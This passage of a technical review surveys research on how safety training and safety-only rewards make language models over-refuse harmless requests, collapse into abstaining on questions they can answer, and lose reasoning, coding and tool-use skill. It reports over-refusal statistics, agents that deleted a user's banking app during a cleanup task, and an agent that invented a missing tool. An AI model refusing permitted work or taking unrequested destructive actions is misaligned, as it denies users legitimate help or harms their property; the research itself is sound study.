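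Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on the requests unrelated to safety, so a single direction does not account for all refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise proposes that no single direction can capture over-refusal across tasks. The shared effect matters more than the exact geometry for explaining how refusal spreads. But all these experiments altered the activations of finished models, so they show that a common control exists without showing that reinforcement learning on a safety score acts through it.

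### The first few tokens

Refusals also share their opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text what usually follows such an opening, so safety training only has to make the opening more likely.

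The chat models differed from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning provides little incentive to change the later tokens. Once the policy always opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful continuation, and training can't penalise text that the policy doesn't produce. The first few tokens then largely determine whether the model refuses any given prompt.

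Training in stages can reduce this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard training on fixed pairs of better and worse responses with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version did.

Reasoning models need a separate explanation because their first tokens begin the reasoning, not the answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models usually began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. On harmful prompts, activity along refusal-related directions dropped sharply at the first generated token in these models but stayed high in ordinary chat models from the same families. Forcing a single safety-related token at that position cut the attack success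 rate on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other.

The paper concerns models that refuse too little, but in its experiments, inserting a safety phrase at the start of every response also made models refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 13.2% to 38.0% in the first model and from 5.2% to 22.4% in the second, but only from 1.6% to 6.0% in Qwen3-8B. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains the model to produce such a phrase itself, over-refusal in the second model reached 74.8%.

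### Declining without a refusal statement

If the stock opening helps refusal to spread, leaving it out of the training data should reduce false refusals. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by fine-tuning base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. They kept the prompts the same and rewrote the safe answers in several forms. A typical safe answer had a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation of the danger. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training.

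| Form of the safe training answers | Harmless XSTest prompts | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then explanation | 39 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44 | 4 |
| Refusal statement only | 48 | 2 |
| One of 15 varied statements, then explanation | 55 | 2 |
| Explanation, then refusal statement | 60 | 4 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 6 |
| Explanation only, naming the requested act | 80 | 5 |

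Removing the refusal statement nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, but made the model slightly less safe. On four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful requests, training on explanations alone was about as safe as the standard form. Opening with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share of harmless prompts answered almost as much as opening with a refusal, which suggests that part of the problem is using any fixed opening only for answers to harmful prompts. Varying the statement helped, but not as much as leaving it out.

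In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". Compliance on harmless prompts with that word fell by 6 to 24 percentage points, depending on the word. Compliance on harmless prompts about money also fell, from 60% to 42%, when a different word was chosen, so the effect was not entirely specific to the chosen word.

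All of this training used imitation, where the developer writes the target answer. Training with a safety-only reward instead reinforces whichever responses score well. A bare refusal and a careful explanation can both receive the full score, and because GRPO averages over length, each token of the shorter response gets more weight. A developer would therefore need another reward, or training examples, to favour the explanation.

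### A theory of abstention collapse

The most detailed mathematical account of how refusal can spread concerns factual questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule that researchers have proposed as a way to stop models from making things up. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. If the model would answer a question correctly with probability $q$, its expected score for answering is

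$$
m(q)=q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda.
$$

Answering is worthwhile when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 82% when $\lambda = 4.5$. A perfectly rational agent would answer the questions above this threshold and abstain on the rest. Che and colleagues prove that a model trained by gradient steps can instead drift towards abstaining on every question, including those it nearly always gets right.

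In the class of models they analyse, this collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of the conditions prevents the collapse.

### Why independent questions do not collapse

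Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question, and let $v=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ be the corresponding log-odds, with a starting value of $v_0$. If each question has its own adjustable $v$, the gradient of the expected score minus the KL penalty is

$$
p(1-p)\big[m(q)-\beta(v-v_0)\big].
$$

It is zero at

$$
v^*=v_0+\frac{m(q)}{\beta},
$$

which is the formula for the best policy applied to two responses, answering and abstaining. Suppose that the model initially answers 88% of the time, $\lambda$ is 4.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. For a question it gets right 95% of the time, $m$ is +0.725, and the probability of answering rises to about 99.99%. For one it gets right 25% of the time, $m$ is −3.125, and the probability falls almost to zero. Each question ends up where it should.

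Now suppose all questions share a single $v$, and 80% are hard like the second and 20% are easy like the first. Their average $m$ is −2.36, so training lowers $v$ for all of them. The easy questions alone would raise $v$, but they are too few and their $m$ is too small to offset the hard ones.

The theory uses a less crude model than this, with log-odds $v=c_0+c_4\phi$. The confidence signal $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and varies from question to question, while $c_0$ and $c_4$ are the same for all questions. In principle, a large enough $c_4$ could separate easy questions from hard ones. But $c_4$ grows only logarithmically with training time, and meanwhile $c_0$ falls, so $v$ falls on the easy questions too. Because $\phi$ is bounded, no question can have a signal strong enough to prevent this early in training.

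### Why the KL penalty does not pull the model back

The factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty, so both terms shrink as answering becomes rare and the factor approaches zero. The table shows the two terms for the mixture of easy and hard questions with one shared $v$, using *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04.

| Probability of answering | Push towards abstaining, from the reward | Pull towards answering, from the KL penalty |
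|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.589 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.023 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

The reward still has the stronger effect at 0.1%, but both effects are now so weak that the model hardly changes. If the developer then removed the penalty for wrong answers, the model would also recover very slowly, because the same small factor would multiply the new reward.

The total KL penalty for abstaining is also limited. Going from an 88% answer rate to zero produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1, which subtracts only 0.085 points at this $\beta$. Answering 88% of the questions loses about 2.1 points per question on average, so never answering scores far better even after the penalty.

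During the collapse, the average reward after training time $t$ is roughly proportional to $-1/t$, so it rises towards zero and looks like steady improvement on a chart. The model can eventually recover once its confidence signal has separated the easy questions well enough, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation needed.

An entropy bonus fades in the same way and does not prevent the collapse. The opposite KL divergence, from the reference model to the policy, would not fade, because its gradient is $p-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the initial probability of answering. This complicates the comparison with GRPO, whose per-token KL estimate has the same average gradient as this opposite divergence if the optimiser holds the sampled responses fixed. However, the correction occurs only when the policy samples an answer, and at an answer rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of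 eight responses contain one. The paper's language-model experiments apply the KL penalty through the reward, so they do not test this case.

### How group normalisation replaces the penalty

GRPO distorts training further once answers become rare, because group normalisation discards the size of the gap between two scores. If seven rollouts in a group of eight abstain and one answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong answer gets −2.65, whether the developer set the penalty at 1, 4.5 or 100. The effective penalty is always 1, so a developer who chose 4.5 gets a threshold for answering of 50% instead of 82%. Training still pushes the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong. But on questions the model gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, training now encourages answers that the rule was meant to discourage.

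Normalisation keeps the correct threshold when answers appear several times per group. On questions between the two thresholds, the opposing pressures can balance at about one answer per group. The group size, rather than the penalty the developer chose, then determines how often the model abstains. Discarding uniform groups, as in *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, doesn't help. It makes each step larger but requires proportionally more rollouts, so the reward causes the same drift per rollout.

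Che and colleagues tested these predictions by training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen language model. When there was fewer than one answer per group on average, the average update did not depend on $\lambda$, as predicted.

### Models that stopped answering questions they could answer

They also trained whole models, Qwen2.5-1.5B in three runs and Qwen2.5-7B in one, on short trivia questions. The model got about 80% of the questions right only 15–35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and refusing ended the response. The updates subtracted a baseline from each reward but did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so group normalisation cannot have caused the results.

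The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

In a control experiment, the researchers repeated each run with the same prompts, random choices and KL penalty, but removed the effect of the reward on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 100%. Penalties on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones, even though answering those still earned points. At the end of the collapsed runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control, the gradient from the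 reward was 108.

The larger model refused more often from the start, answering only about half of the easy questions when it could refuse. It also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near a 0.01% answer rate for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end of the run its median probability of answering was 100%, though the mean was only 65%. The theory predicts this kind of late recovery, but a single run can't show how reliably it happens.

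### Moving abstention out of training

The proposed repair is to make the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The developer compares $c$ with the threshold only when the model is in use, and withholds the answer if the confidence is too low. The training score is

$$
\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2,
$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient with respect to $c$ averages $2(q-c)$, which moves the reported confidence towards the true chance of being correct. It contains no factor that disappears as answering becomes rare, because the model always answers.

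The weight $\alpha$ on correctness must be greater than 1. Without the correctness term, a model that is right half the time and reports 0.5 scores 0.75, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 scores a perfect 1. Training on this score would then reward the model for getting worse at difficult questions.

With $\alpha = 2$, the smaller model's coverage (the share of questions it would answer in use) rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In both models, a small added component computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

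### How far the theory applies to safety training

The theory concerns wrong answers rather than harm, and parts of it change when it is applied to safety. If a refusal earns a safety score of 1 and an answer earns $s \le 1$, the gain from answering is $s-1$, which is never positive. Under the trivia rule, easy questions counteract the drift towards abstention and eventually make recovery possible. No prompts do this under a safety-only reward, so if the same mechanism operates, collapse should occur more easily. Adding harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward, as in TARS, restores this effect.

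Other differences make collapse less likely. A model that doesn't know a fact can avoid the penalty only by abstaining, but a model facing a harmful request can often give a safe answer that is still of some use, such as general information or a warning. If the model already produces such answers, training can make them more common without increasing refusals. An ordinary model also doesn't have to choose between two symbols at the start of a response. It can refuse in many ways and at any point, and Che and colleagues did not test free-form refusals.

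The theorems do not cover an ordinary Transformer either, the type of network behind these models. They assume that separate parameters produce the content of answers and refusals, and that a distinct shared term controls the decision to answer, whereas a Transformer uses the same parameters for both kinds of content and has no such term. The trivia experiments show that the collapse can still occur in a Transformer, but they used one model family and a mixture of questions chosen to satisfy the first condition. The analysis also leaves out clipping and length averaging.

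Che and colleagues cite two projects, TruthRL and TIAR, that used the same kind of rule with a penalty of 1 and reduced made-up answers without runaway abstention. At that value, group normalisation leaves the effective penalty unchanged, and the training questions may have been easy enough for answering to score higher than abstaining on average.

In the PPO results of Xue and colleagues, refusals rose to 98.5% on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which contains requests that look dangerous, but stayed at zero on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. If one shared term controlled refusal on every prompt, refusals should have risen on both. This suggests another limit to the theory, because in safety training the sharing it requires may hold within a group of similar prompts and be much weaker between groups.

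## How safety training lowers task competence

After safety training, a model can keep answering mathematics problems, as the PPO model of Xue and colleagues did, but get more of them wrong. In a small example from *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Before safety training, the model found the right word after several hundred words of reasoning. After safety training, it still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

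### The safety tax in supervised training

Huang and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, each for five passes through 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate fixed answers. This method uses no rollouts, scorer or reward, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effects of safety-only rewards.

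The comparison covers two sets of training answers, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Each DirectRefusal answer gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then refuses. SafeChain answers contain long reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek-R1 model. The table gives percentages for the model s1.1-32B. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
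|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it halved the model's accuracy, leaving it lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

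The other two models each lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one lost 1 point and the other lost 8. The share of harmful answers from the model that lost 8 points went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so safety training can lower a model's competence without making it safer.

Some of the wrong answers may have been refusals. DirectRefusal contains no ordinary questions to teach the model when to answer. Xue and colleagues did include ordinary instructions in their data, but imitation training still made their model refuse nearly all GSM8K problems.

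### Distance from the model's own outputs

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the loss of task competence to the gap between the training answers and what the model would have written itself. To narrow this gap, they asked the model to rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trained it on the results. They kept the original when the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or turned into commentary on the task.

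One experiment used s1.1-7B and three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and it refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts.

| Training data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, rewritten data | Harmless prompts answered, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
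| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 81.2 |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost accuracy for two of the three datasets, with little loss of safety. With DirectRefusal, for example, it lowered the average safety rate from 99.5% to 96.3%.

A general tendency to refuse can't explain the whole loss of accuracy. The model trained on R1-ACT answered far more harmless prompts than the one trained on STAR-1 (last column), yet its accuracy was only about half as high.

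As Xie and colleagues raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's responses to mathematics problems became less like those it gave before training. They then held the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from zero to 100%. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the responses became more like its earlier ones again. Both experiments apparently include a run on 600 original examples. The results of those two runs differ by 12.6 points, so individual figures are noisy, but both trends are much larger than that difference.

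The similarity scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that gets worse at mathematics for any reason will write different solutions. Xie and colleagues also attribute some of the low similarity to stock safety phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They measured similarity on mathematics problems, so the model had probably refused some of them.

The explanation also fits a result from Huang and colleagues. The model that lost only 1 point with SafeChain was a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, so the SafeChain data came from a closely related model. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own rollouts, so there is no initial gap between the training data and the model's own outputs. If that gap is the main cause, a safety reward should do less damage than imitation. Xie and colleagues did not test their method with reinforcement learning.

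### Shorter reasoning

Safety training may also teach a model to stop reasoning too early. Training on DirectRefusal, which contains short reasoning, reduced s1.1-32B's accuracy more than four times as much as training on SafeChain did, and responses in the early TARS runs also became much shorter. But DirectRefusal and SafeChain differ in more than length. Rewriting a short stock passage probably changes its length too, so the experiments by Xie and colleagues don't separate the effect of length from that of distance. Xie and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found a better balance between safety and reasoning with shorter reasoning in the training data.

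Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) looked for a related effect, a loss of exploration, in *Beyond SFT*. They measured a model's uncertainty (entropy) at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where its reasoning may change course. On AIME problems, average entropy was 3.12 before safety training, 2.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They link the lower entropy after fine-tuning to weaker reasoning, but the fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024 barely changed, going from 46.3% to 46.9%.

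### Forgetting and on-policy training

Training on a new task can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings, including copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned mathematics, science questions or tool use. GRPO used a binary success reward and no KL penalty. The language models trained with GRPO improved at the new task, and their scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed close to what they were before. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on those benchmarks, most sharply after mathematics training.

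The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which training labels would give full accuracy with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore protects old skills because it tends to change the model's behaviour only a little.

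Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own current outputs. A simpler method that reinforced the model's own correct outputs and ignored wrong ones caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. An offline method that used both correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

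Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. If the model can represent any policy, the closest one drops the failed responses and keeps the others in their original proportions, as with the binary scorer in the earlier worked example. Its KL divergence from the original model is $\log(1/s)$, where $s$ is the original success rate. If success means a safe response, a model that is already safe 95% of the time needs a shift of 0.05, while one that is safe 1% of the time needs 4.6. By this reasoning, training a very unsafe model should cause more forgetting than training a mostly safe one.

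None of these experiments used a safety score, and the theorem covers only binary rewards, which give all safe responses the same reward. With a graded scorer that rates refusals highest, a model can earn more reward by refusing more often than the nearest safe policy does.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied on-policy training to safety, though without a reward. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own response $y$ to a prompt $q$. A frozen copy, the teacher, reads the same prompt with an extra instruction $c$, which encourages refusal if the prompt is harmful and help if it is harmless. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at every token by reducing

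$$
\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,q,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big).
$$

In practice, they averaged this divergence with its reverse. The student never sees the instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour itself.

Fu and colleagues compared on-policy training with supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of fixed answers: SafeChain answers, written by another model, and safe answers that the student model had written before training. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy in mathematics, science and programming was 68.3% before training. It fell to 63.8% after training on SafeChain, 64.8% after training on the student's own fixed answers, and 67.9% after on-policy training.

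Using the student's own answers recovered only 1 point, while on-policy training recovered another 3. This suggests that the distance between the data and the model is only part of the problem. But the on-policy method also learns from the teacher's full probabilities at each token instead of a single written answer, so on-policy sampling may not explain all of the additional gain.

Fu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning spreads its changes too widely. On harmful prompts, the teacher and the original model differed most in the first ten tokens of the response and much less after the thirtieth. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, including the many that have little to do with whether the model refuses. *EOPSA* (2026), which develops a more efficient version of the method, also criticises reinforcement learning for giving one coarse reward to a whole response.

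A model can remain accurate after safety training but refuse more harmless requests. After on-policy training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.0%, but its refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts rose from 0% to 20.8%.

### When the reward ignores a skill

A model can lose a skill even when it is trained on-policy. One small GRPO experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with a reward only for putting the final answer inside the requested tags. Over 100 steps, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.0, while accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of that drop came in the first 20 steps, when accuracy fell to 0.060.

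Responses had a limit of 512 tokens, so a response that skipped the working and went straight to a tagged answer was more likely to finish within the limit and earn the reward. This may explain the fall. In a second run, 70% of the reward came from accuracy and 30% from format. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325.

These are single runs on a very small model, and they used a format reward rather than a safety reward. They still show that GRPO can destroy a skill when the reward doesn't depend on it.

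### Reinforcement learning on a safety signal

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on safety rewards in *SAVeR²*. As baselines for their method, they trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO and PPO, using the safety of the response as the only reward signal. The table shows accuracy for the seven-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval test programming, and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects.

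| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 | 89.6 | 48.6 | 65.5 |
| GRPO, safety signal | 53.3 | 91.8 | 34.9 | 84.8 | 43.9 | 61.8 |
| PPO, safety signal | 53.3 | 92.2 | 31.3 | 84.8 | 48.9 | 62.1 |
| SAVeR² | 56.7 | 93.1 | 33.7 | 90.2 | 50.4 | 64.8 |

The safety signal lowered scores by 3 to 4 points on average, far less than DirectRefusal did in supervised training. Mathematics scores hardly fell, since the drop on AIME amounts to one problem out of 30. Programming scores fell by about 5 to 8 points, which a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed. The average drop was about 2 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1 point in a 14-billion-parameter one.

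Reinforcement learning did not always beat supervised fine-tuning in these tests. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% after supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, almost the same as with GRPO. In the larger model, GRPO did better, scoring 72.5% against 68.7% for supervised fine-tuning. TARS, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, left the seven-billion-parameter model at 63.5%.

SAVeR² replaces the single signal with four scores from a GPT-4o judge. They measure whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers constructive advice. The training data also include mathematics, programming and general questions, with rewards for correct answers.

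Each training step therefore has one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and one for reasoning, $g_r$. If their inner product is negative, the safety update would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

$$
\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.
$$

For example, if $g_s=(1,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(1,0)$. A small enough safety update then doesn't harm performance on the reasoning data, but it can still harm skills those data don't cover.

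Sun and colleagues write that SAVeR² effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average scores support this claim, but the LiveCodeBench score still fell by 6 points, slightly more than with GRPO on the plain safety signal. Without the reasoning data, SAVeR² scored 90.6% on MATH-500 and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. With the data but without the gradient correction, it scored 90.6% and 32.5%. Both components seem to help, but only by a few points.

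The model that kept its reasoning skill also refused many harmless requests. Its average refusal rate on three over-refusal tests rose from 4.7% before training to 47.7% after SAVeR² training without special harmless prompts. This version's safety scores match those in the main results, so it is apparently the same model. Adding harmless prompts with their own rewards reduced the rate to 22.3%.

Jia and colleagues found no loss of reasoning ability when they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE++, an algorithm similar to PPO but without a value model. The model's score on AIR-Bench, which measures refusal of harmful requests, rose from 0.26 to 0.66. Its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 49.5% on AIME 2024 and barely changed on MATH-500 and GPQA. Qwen3-8B also became safer, losing 1.2 points on GPQA and none on the three mathematics tests.

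Jia and colleagues took their training prompts from STAR-1 but used a general preference model for the reward, as in the TARS experiment with GRM, so their experiment does not test a safety-only reward. They also did not measure programming, where the model trained by Sun and colleagues lost the most, so the different reward may not explain all of the difference in results.

### Function calling in tool-using agents

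An agent that can search the web, send messages or delete files has to choose the right tool and give it the right inputs. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how this skill changes under different safety rewards. The experiments used GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, on 2,353 synthetic tasks: 2,000 harmful, 235 legitimate but sensitive, and 118 harmless.

One baseline used Qwen3Guard to score the agent's final response, given the user's request. The reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard classified the response as safe, −1 if it did not, and −0.5 if the response was unfinished. The reward did not depend on how well the agent used its tools.

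A rule-based baseline rewarded tool use. On harmless tasks, the agent earned a reward of 1 for calling any tool. On sensitive tasks, it had to call at least one tool and use only tools on a safe list. On harmful tasks, it had to refuse without calling any tools.

RUBAS scores four aspects of behaviour:

- **Tool-use safety:** whether the agent calls suitable tools, in a permitted order.
- **Argument safety:** whether the inputs to those tools are free of private data and within safe limits.
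- **Response safety:** whether the final message is safe.
- **Helpfulness:** whether the agent completes a legitimate task.

GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each task. Programs check all of them except whether the agent refused, which Qwen3Guard decides. The weighted share of criteria met becomes a score $r_i$ from −1 to 1 for each aspect, and the reward is their weighted average:

$$
R=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.
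$$

Helpfulness has a weight of 3 on harmless tasks, where each of the others has 0.5, and no weight on harmful tasks. An agent that meets every safety criterion on a harmless task but does nothing useful gets a reward of $(0.5+0.5+0.5-3)/4.5$, or about −0.33, whereas the guard would give it 1. RUBAS also subtracts 0.6 if the agent leaves its reasoning empty.

The table shows function-calling accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and, in brackets, the average risk across four agent safety tests. The last two rows give results for offline methods: supervised fine-tuning on safe examples, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses.

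| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 (52.7) | 85.3 (54.8) | 68.4 (37.1) |
| Guard model | 79.2 (26.0) | 82.3 (27.7) | 0.0 (20.7) |
| Rules | 80.8 (24.2) | 81.2 (26.4) | 0.0 (24.6) |
| RUBAS | 79.5 (15.9) | 82.5 (24.8) | 71.0 (28.2) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6 (39.1) | 57.0 (38.1) | 65.0 (36.8) |
| DPO | 60.7 (37.6) | 0.2 (11.8) | 0.0 (6.9) |

On Qwen3-8B, the guard-model reward lowered function-calling accuracy by 4.5 points and RUBAS lowered it by 4.2. RUBAS's detailed rubric made the agent safer but preserved hardly any more skill than the guard-model reward did. Both improved the model's score on a related test of whether agents make things up when using tools, from 33.6 to 56.3 with the guard-model reward and to 61.6 with RUBAS.

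On GLM-4.7-Flash, both baseline rewards reduced function calling to zero. Loye and colleagues call a run degenerate if accuracy falls below 0.5% and most test responses contain repetitive text or no tool call. They repeated each such run with two more random seeds, and every repeat also collapsed, so an unlucky seed is an unlikely explanation. Repetitive text clearly shows a loss of skill, but a missing tool call could also be a refusal, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

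The collapsed models look safer than the working one on safety tests because an agent that can't operate its tools can do little damage with them. With the guard-model reward, GLM had an average risk of 20.7, compared with 28.2 for RUBAS, so a developer who looked only at the safety tests would have chosen the collapsed model.

The lack of credit for tool use can't fully explain the collapse, since the rule-based reward gave such credit and failed too. It gave that credit on only 15% of the tasks, but GLM kept working when trained with RUBAS on the same tasks. Loye and colleagues suggest that coarse rewards don't distinguish a well-founded refusal from an empty response. They also suspect that GLM is fragile because it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. RUBAS's penalty for empty reasoning, which the baselines lacked, may also have helped. Two models still collapsed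 when trained with DPO on preference pairs ranked by the RUBAS reward, so detailed scores alone don't ensure stability.

Loye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with each part of the rubric removed in turn. Removing response safety lowered the safety score (100 minus the average risk) by 12.0 points, and removing tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7. Neither change had much effect on function calling. Removing argument safety raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered function calling by 3.8, perhaps because these criteria also teach the agent to fill in inputs correctly. Removing helpfulness lowered function calling by only 2.1 points, to 77.4%, so a reward without direct credit for helpfulness did not cause a collapse on this model.

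One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to tell caution from lost skill. A user asks an agent to free up phone space by clearing unnecessary files and apps. The agents trained with the guard-model and rule-based rewards looked up the installed apps and deleted two, including a banking app. The RUBAS agent asked the user which apps to remove, which Loye and colleagues count as a success. But it mistakenly reasoned that no tool could show app sizes. The search tool the other agents used returned those sizes, so the RUBAS agent could have checked them without deleting anything.

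## Adding a reward for helpfulness

RUBAS rewarded agents for completing legitimate tasks as well as for staying safe. Developers of chat models have tried versions of this that differ in how they combine the scores and in which prompts each score covers. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard-only reward described earlier made a four-billion-parameter Qwen model almost perfectly safe, but only by making it refuse far more often. A hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusal avoided this, and still raised the model's safety, as judged by WildGuard, from about 60% to over 97%.

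### Switching between two reward models

The team behind *Llama 2* used a rule to choose between its separate safety and helpfulness reward models. If $S$ is a response's safety score and $H$ its helpfulness score, the reward was

$$
R=
\begin{cases}
H & \text{if the prompt has no safety tag and } S\ge 0.15,\\
S & \text{in every other case.}
\end{cases}
$$ Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. Before running PPO, the team rescaled the rewards and subtracted a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

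On an untagged prompt, a response must first pass a safety threshold and is then scored on helpfulness. A refusal passes easily but scores badly on helpfulness. On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score alone, so the model gets no reward for helpfulness even when the prompt is harmless.

The gate also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below 0.15. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that scores above the threshold is rewarded only for helpfulness. The rule also makes the reward jump at the threshold. A response with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a very helpful one with a safety score of 0.16 might earn 0.9.

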